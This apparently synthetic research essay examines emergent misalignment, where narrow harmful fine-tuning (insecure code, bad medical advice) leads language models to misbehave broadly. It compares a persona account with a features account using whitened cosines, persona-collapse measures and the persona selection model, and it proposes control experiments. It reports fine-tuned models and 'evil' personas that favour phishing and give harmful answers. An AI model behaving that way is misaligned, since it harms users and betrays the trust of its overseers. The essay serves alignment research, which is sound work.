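If different datasets strengthened the same character, the persona directions computed from them should be similar. This similarity is hard to measure, since two vectors can look alike only because both have a large component in a direction of high variance.

Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the activations until they vary equally in every direction. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much they vary in each direction and which entries vary together, the usual whitened cosine is

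$$\cos_w(d_1, d_2) = \frac{d_1^\top \Sigma^{-1} d_2}{\sqrt{(d_1^\top \Sigma^{-1} d_1)(d_2^\top \Sigma^{-1} d_2)}}$$

A high-variance entry can account for nearly all the apparent similarity between two vectors. For example, (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2) have an ordinary cosine of 0.5. If the first entry has a standard deviation of 10 and the other two have a standard deviation of 1, dividing each entry by its standard deviation gives (0.2, 2, 0) and (0.2, 0, 2), which have a cosine of only 0.01.

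Drake and Eberstadt used whitened cosines to measure the similarity between their four datasets' persona directions. The highest was 0.27, between insecure code and medical advice, which is far below the 0.75 or more between training runs on the same code. A cosine of 0.27 means that two directions share only 7% of their squared length, so if these directions represent personas, most of each one is specific to its dataset.

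Across four training runs, the code direction's overlap with the medical direction ranged from 0.18 to 0.30, so the gap is not due to one unusual run. But agreement between runs was measured only for insecure code. If directions from repeated runs on financial or sports advice agreed less well, the low overlaps for those datasets would be weaker evidence.

Another of their results makes the low overlap less decisive. The persona directions in the base and chat models had a whitened cosine of only 0.31, barely above the 0.27 between code and medical advice. If the base and chat directions represent the same persona, a cosine near 0.3 isn't enough to show that two datasets produce different personas. Chat training may have changed how the model represents the same persona.

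Whitening also doesn't measure effects on behaviour. It gives equal weight to directions in which activations hardly vary and directions in which they vary a lot, regardless of which ones later layers use. Removing one dataset's direction from a model trained on another does test the effect on behaviour. In Drake and Eberstadt's models, removing the code direction did not repair the medical model, which is better evidence against a single shared persona than the angles are.

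### A damaged ability to keep characters apart

All of this assumes that the fine-tuned model still represents characters properly and has moved towards a bad one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to represent different characters and keep them distinct. If so, a persona score could predict behaviour less well after the fine-tuning whose effects it is supposed to explain.

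GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models answered 30 questions from a moral questionnaire while playing each of 100 characters. They answered each question ten times per character, on a scale from 0 to 5. Training on insecure code pushed the answers towards the extremes. In GPT-4o, the share of 0s and 5s rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after training on secure code. Its answers also became less stable. The ten ratings differed by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 pairs of question and character, compared with 2 after training on secure code.

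The models hadn't simply become worse at everything. None had a statistically detectable loss of accuracy on a general-knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a lookup task with the same answer format.

The word "collapse" fits some of the results poorly. Costa and Vicente measure susceptibility (S), which is how far apart the characters' average answers are. S rose by 70% on average because extreme answers put the characters further apart, whereas it should fall if the model can no longer tell characters apart. Their other measure, robustness (R), is the inverse of the variation between repeated answers. R fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code.

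Multiplying S by R compares the differences between characters with the noise within each one. Costa and Vicente report the changes in both for GPT-4o on a second questionnaire, about personality. After training on insecure code, S rose by 88% and R fell by 77%, so the product was 1.88 × 0.23, or 43% of its original value. After training on secure code, S rose by 1% and R fell by 57%, which also gives 43%. Harmful training made the answers more extreme, but by this measure it made the characters no harder to tell apart than harmless training did.

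They also looked inside one model, Qwen3-235B, and recorded its activations for 1,000 characters. To count how many directions the characters differ along, they used the participation ratio:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal direction. The ratio is 10 when the variance is spread equally over ten directions, and 1 when it all lies along one. At the final layer, the ratio fell by 7 percentage points more after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was half a percentage point. With one training run per dataset, this is weak evidence of damage.

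A simpler comparison raises a more serious problem for the persona account. When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to moral concerns about care and fairness. When the models trained on insecure code answered without a role, most of them gave high ratings to nearly all moral concerns. Those models don't answer like any of the toxic characters Costa and Vicente tried, though they might resemble one that nobody has tried.

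### The strongest case for personas

The most general argument for a persona level comes from the persona selection model, which Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic set out in 2026. The philosophical paper *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises the argument as follows. People write most text, so working out what sort of person is writing helps a model predict the next word. Pretraining therefore teaches the model to infer and imitate characters, and chat training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the default. Harmful fine-tuning then gives the model evidence about what sort of character the assistant is.

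Bayes' rule expresses the idea. For a character c and training examples D, each with a prompt x_j and an answer y_j,

$$P(c \mid D) \propto P(c)\prod_j P(y_j \mid x_j, c)$$

Suppose the odds that the assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and that a malicious assistant gives a certain kind of bad answer half the time while a well-meaning one gives it 1% of the time. Each bad example multiplies the odds by 50, so three examples bring them to 125 to 1 in favour of malice. This calculation illustrates why a little narrow evidence could change behaviour everywhere, though training doesn't literally perform it. Someone who knows only that the assistant now seems malicious can predict its behaviour in areas the training data never covered.

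Beckmann and Butlin suggest how a network could do this. Training on insecure code can't plausibly teach a model which dictators to invite to dinner, so the routes to such answers must already exist. They propose that persona directions act as gates that open whole sets of these routes at once. Steering works best in the middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones, which fits this view because the gates would already have acted by then.

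Beckmann and Butlin describe a persona as a region in a space with a few dimensions. Christina Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles and measured how the activations varied between roles. Capturing 70% of the variation took 4 dimensions in one model, 8 in another and 19 in the third. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that models tend to settle in certain regions of this space, such as the assistant's, and are hard to move out of them. They distinguish these personas from roles that a model merely plays. In work they cite, convincing role-play of historical figures left a model's internal representation of truth mostly intact, whereas emergent misalignment changed it more broadly.

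They also ran their own small experiment on Qwen3 32B, which had drifted into calling itself a "ghost in the machine" during a long conversation. They edited only the keys and values stored for its earlier replies, shifting them by about 15% along the direction that distinguishes the assistant from other characters. The model had called itself a ghost in all ten answers to "who are you?" before the edit, and called itself a language model in all ten afterwards. The persona had a causal role and persisted through the conversation, although the experiment involved no fine-tuning.

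Their most relevant argument here is about prediction. Some philosophers hold that we should attribute beliefs and desires to whatever unit makes behaviour easiest to predict. A description with a few personas would predict a conversation like this one better than a description in which the model is always a helpful assistant following instructions. On this view, this better prediction is a reason to treat personas as real units.

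### What a family of related features could explain

That argument compares personas with a description that has no personas, not with a list of latents, which could also include a number for how assistant-like the model currently is. Persona space is itself a list of 4 to 19 numbers, which leave out 30% of the variation.

The other arguments for a persona are also consistent with a family of related features. A direction can affect answers in every context without representing a character, as a direction that makes a model answer in German would. Chen and colleagues found that the persona vectors for different traits shift together during fine-tuning, but this happens automatically if the vectors overlap.

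Beckmann and Butlin cite highly correlated misalignment directions from medical and sports advice as evidence that different datasets lead to the same region. In Drake and Eberstadt's models, the cosine similarity between the medical and sports directions was 0.10 after whitening, which corrects for uneven variance. The evidence for convergence may therefore depend on whether researchers make this correction.

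Researchers found a direction that tracks how much a model favours a task. In the ordinary assistant it responds strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email, but in an evil persona it responds strongly to phishing. The persona therefore changes how other features respond, and someone who knew only how those features behave in the assistant would wrongly expect a weak response to phishing in the evil persona. Someone who had also measured the direction's current activation would not need to know the persona to avoid this mistake. Knowing the persona helps predict features that nobody has measured yet.

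Two findings would favour personas over a family of features. First, a persona score fitted on some traits would predict held-out traits better than a list of latents fitted on the same data. Second, the score would have the same effect whichever latents raised it. So far, the evidence on the first is mixed, because self-description followed harmful behaviour for three datasets but not for three others, and the evidence on the second is mostly negative.

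### A fair comparison

A fair test would fine-tune one chat model separately on many harmful and harmless datasets, with several training runs for each. Researchers would then compare how well the persona and the separate features predict behaviour on entire datasets and traits that they had not used for fitting. If they held out only single answers, either description could predict well just because it revealed which dataset the model was trained on.

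To compare the three descriptions fairly, researchers would measure them all on the same prompts before the model starts to answer, so that no score merely reflects harmful words the model has already written. They would also use the same fitting method for all three and repeat the comparison with different numbers of models, since a simpler description has an advantage when data are scarce.

| Result | What it would suggest |
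|---|---|
| The persona score predicts best with few models, and nothing overtakes it as models are added | One number captures nearly everything relevant |
| The persona score predicts best with few models, but the latents overtake it | The persona is a useful summary that leaves something out |
| The latents predict best throughout | The persona adds nothing to prediction |
| The full activation eventually beats both | Part of the cause lies outside the score and the chosen latents |

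The persona score also needs to be compared with other single-number predictors, such as a hostility score or the misalignment rate within the training domain. Either might predict behaviour just as well without any reference to a character.

The intervention test would raise the persona score by the same amount in several ways. If the score is the component of the activation along a unit vector v, adding α times a latent's direction d_i raises it by α(v · d_i). To raise the score by Δ, the researcher would therefore use

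$$\alpha_i = \frac{\Delta}{v \cdot d_i}$$

for each latent in turn and compare the resulting profiles of misbehaviour. Latents almost perpendicular to v need enormous strengths and should be left out. The reverse test would move the activation at right angles to v, by amounts that occur naturally, and leave the score unchanged. If the score is a valid variable, the first set of interventions should all change behaviour in the same way, and the second set should not change it.

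Another control is a told copy, which is the model before fine-tuning with the training examples, or a description of them, in its prompt. Comparing it with the fine-tuned model would show whether training did anything that reading the training data wouldn't do. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes this control for studies that describe AI systems in psychiatric terms, and none of the 43 studies it reviews had used one. The control also suits emergent misalignment well. Under the persona selection model, training examples are evidence about a character, and a model might draw the same conclusion from evidence in its prompt.

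If the told copy reads a few hundred examples of bad medical advice and then misbehaves in other areas just as the fine-tuned model does, that would fit the persona selection model. It would also fit any account in which the model continues a pattern of bad answers. A second copy that reads good medical advice would show how much of the effect comes from the long prompt alone. If the told copy behaves normally, fine-tuning did something that reading the examples didn't, but this follows only if the copy can use such examples. Schulz and Scheuber therefore require the copy to pass a separate task first.

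The told copy is most informative if its persona score matches the fine-tuned model's but its behaviour doesn't, because the score must then leave out something that training changed. Costa and Vicente describe a result that hints at such a difference. They report that Li, Dai and colleagues found that the distance between a question and the training data predicts how harmful a fine-tuned model's answer will be, and that this relationship is different in a model prompted to act evil. But that prompt states the character outright, whereas a told copy has to infer one from the examples, so a told copy could behave differently from a model prompted to act evil.
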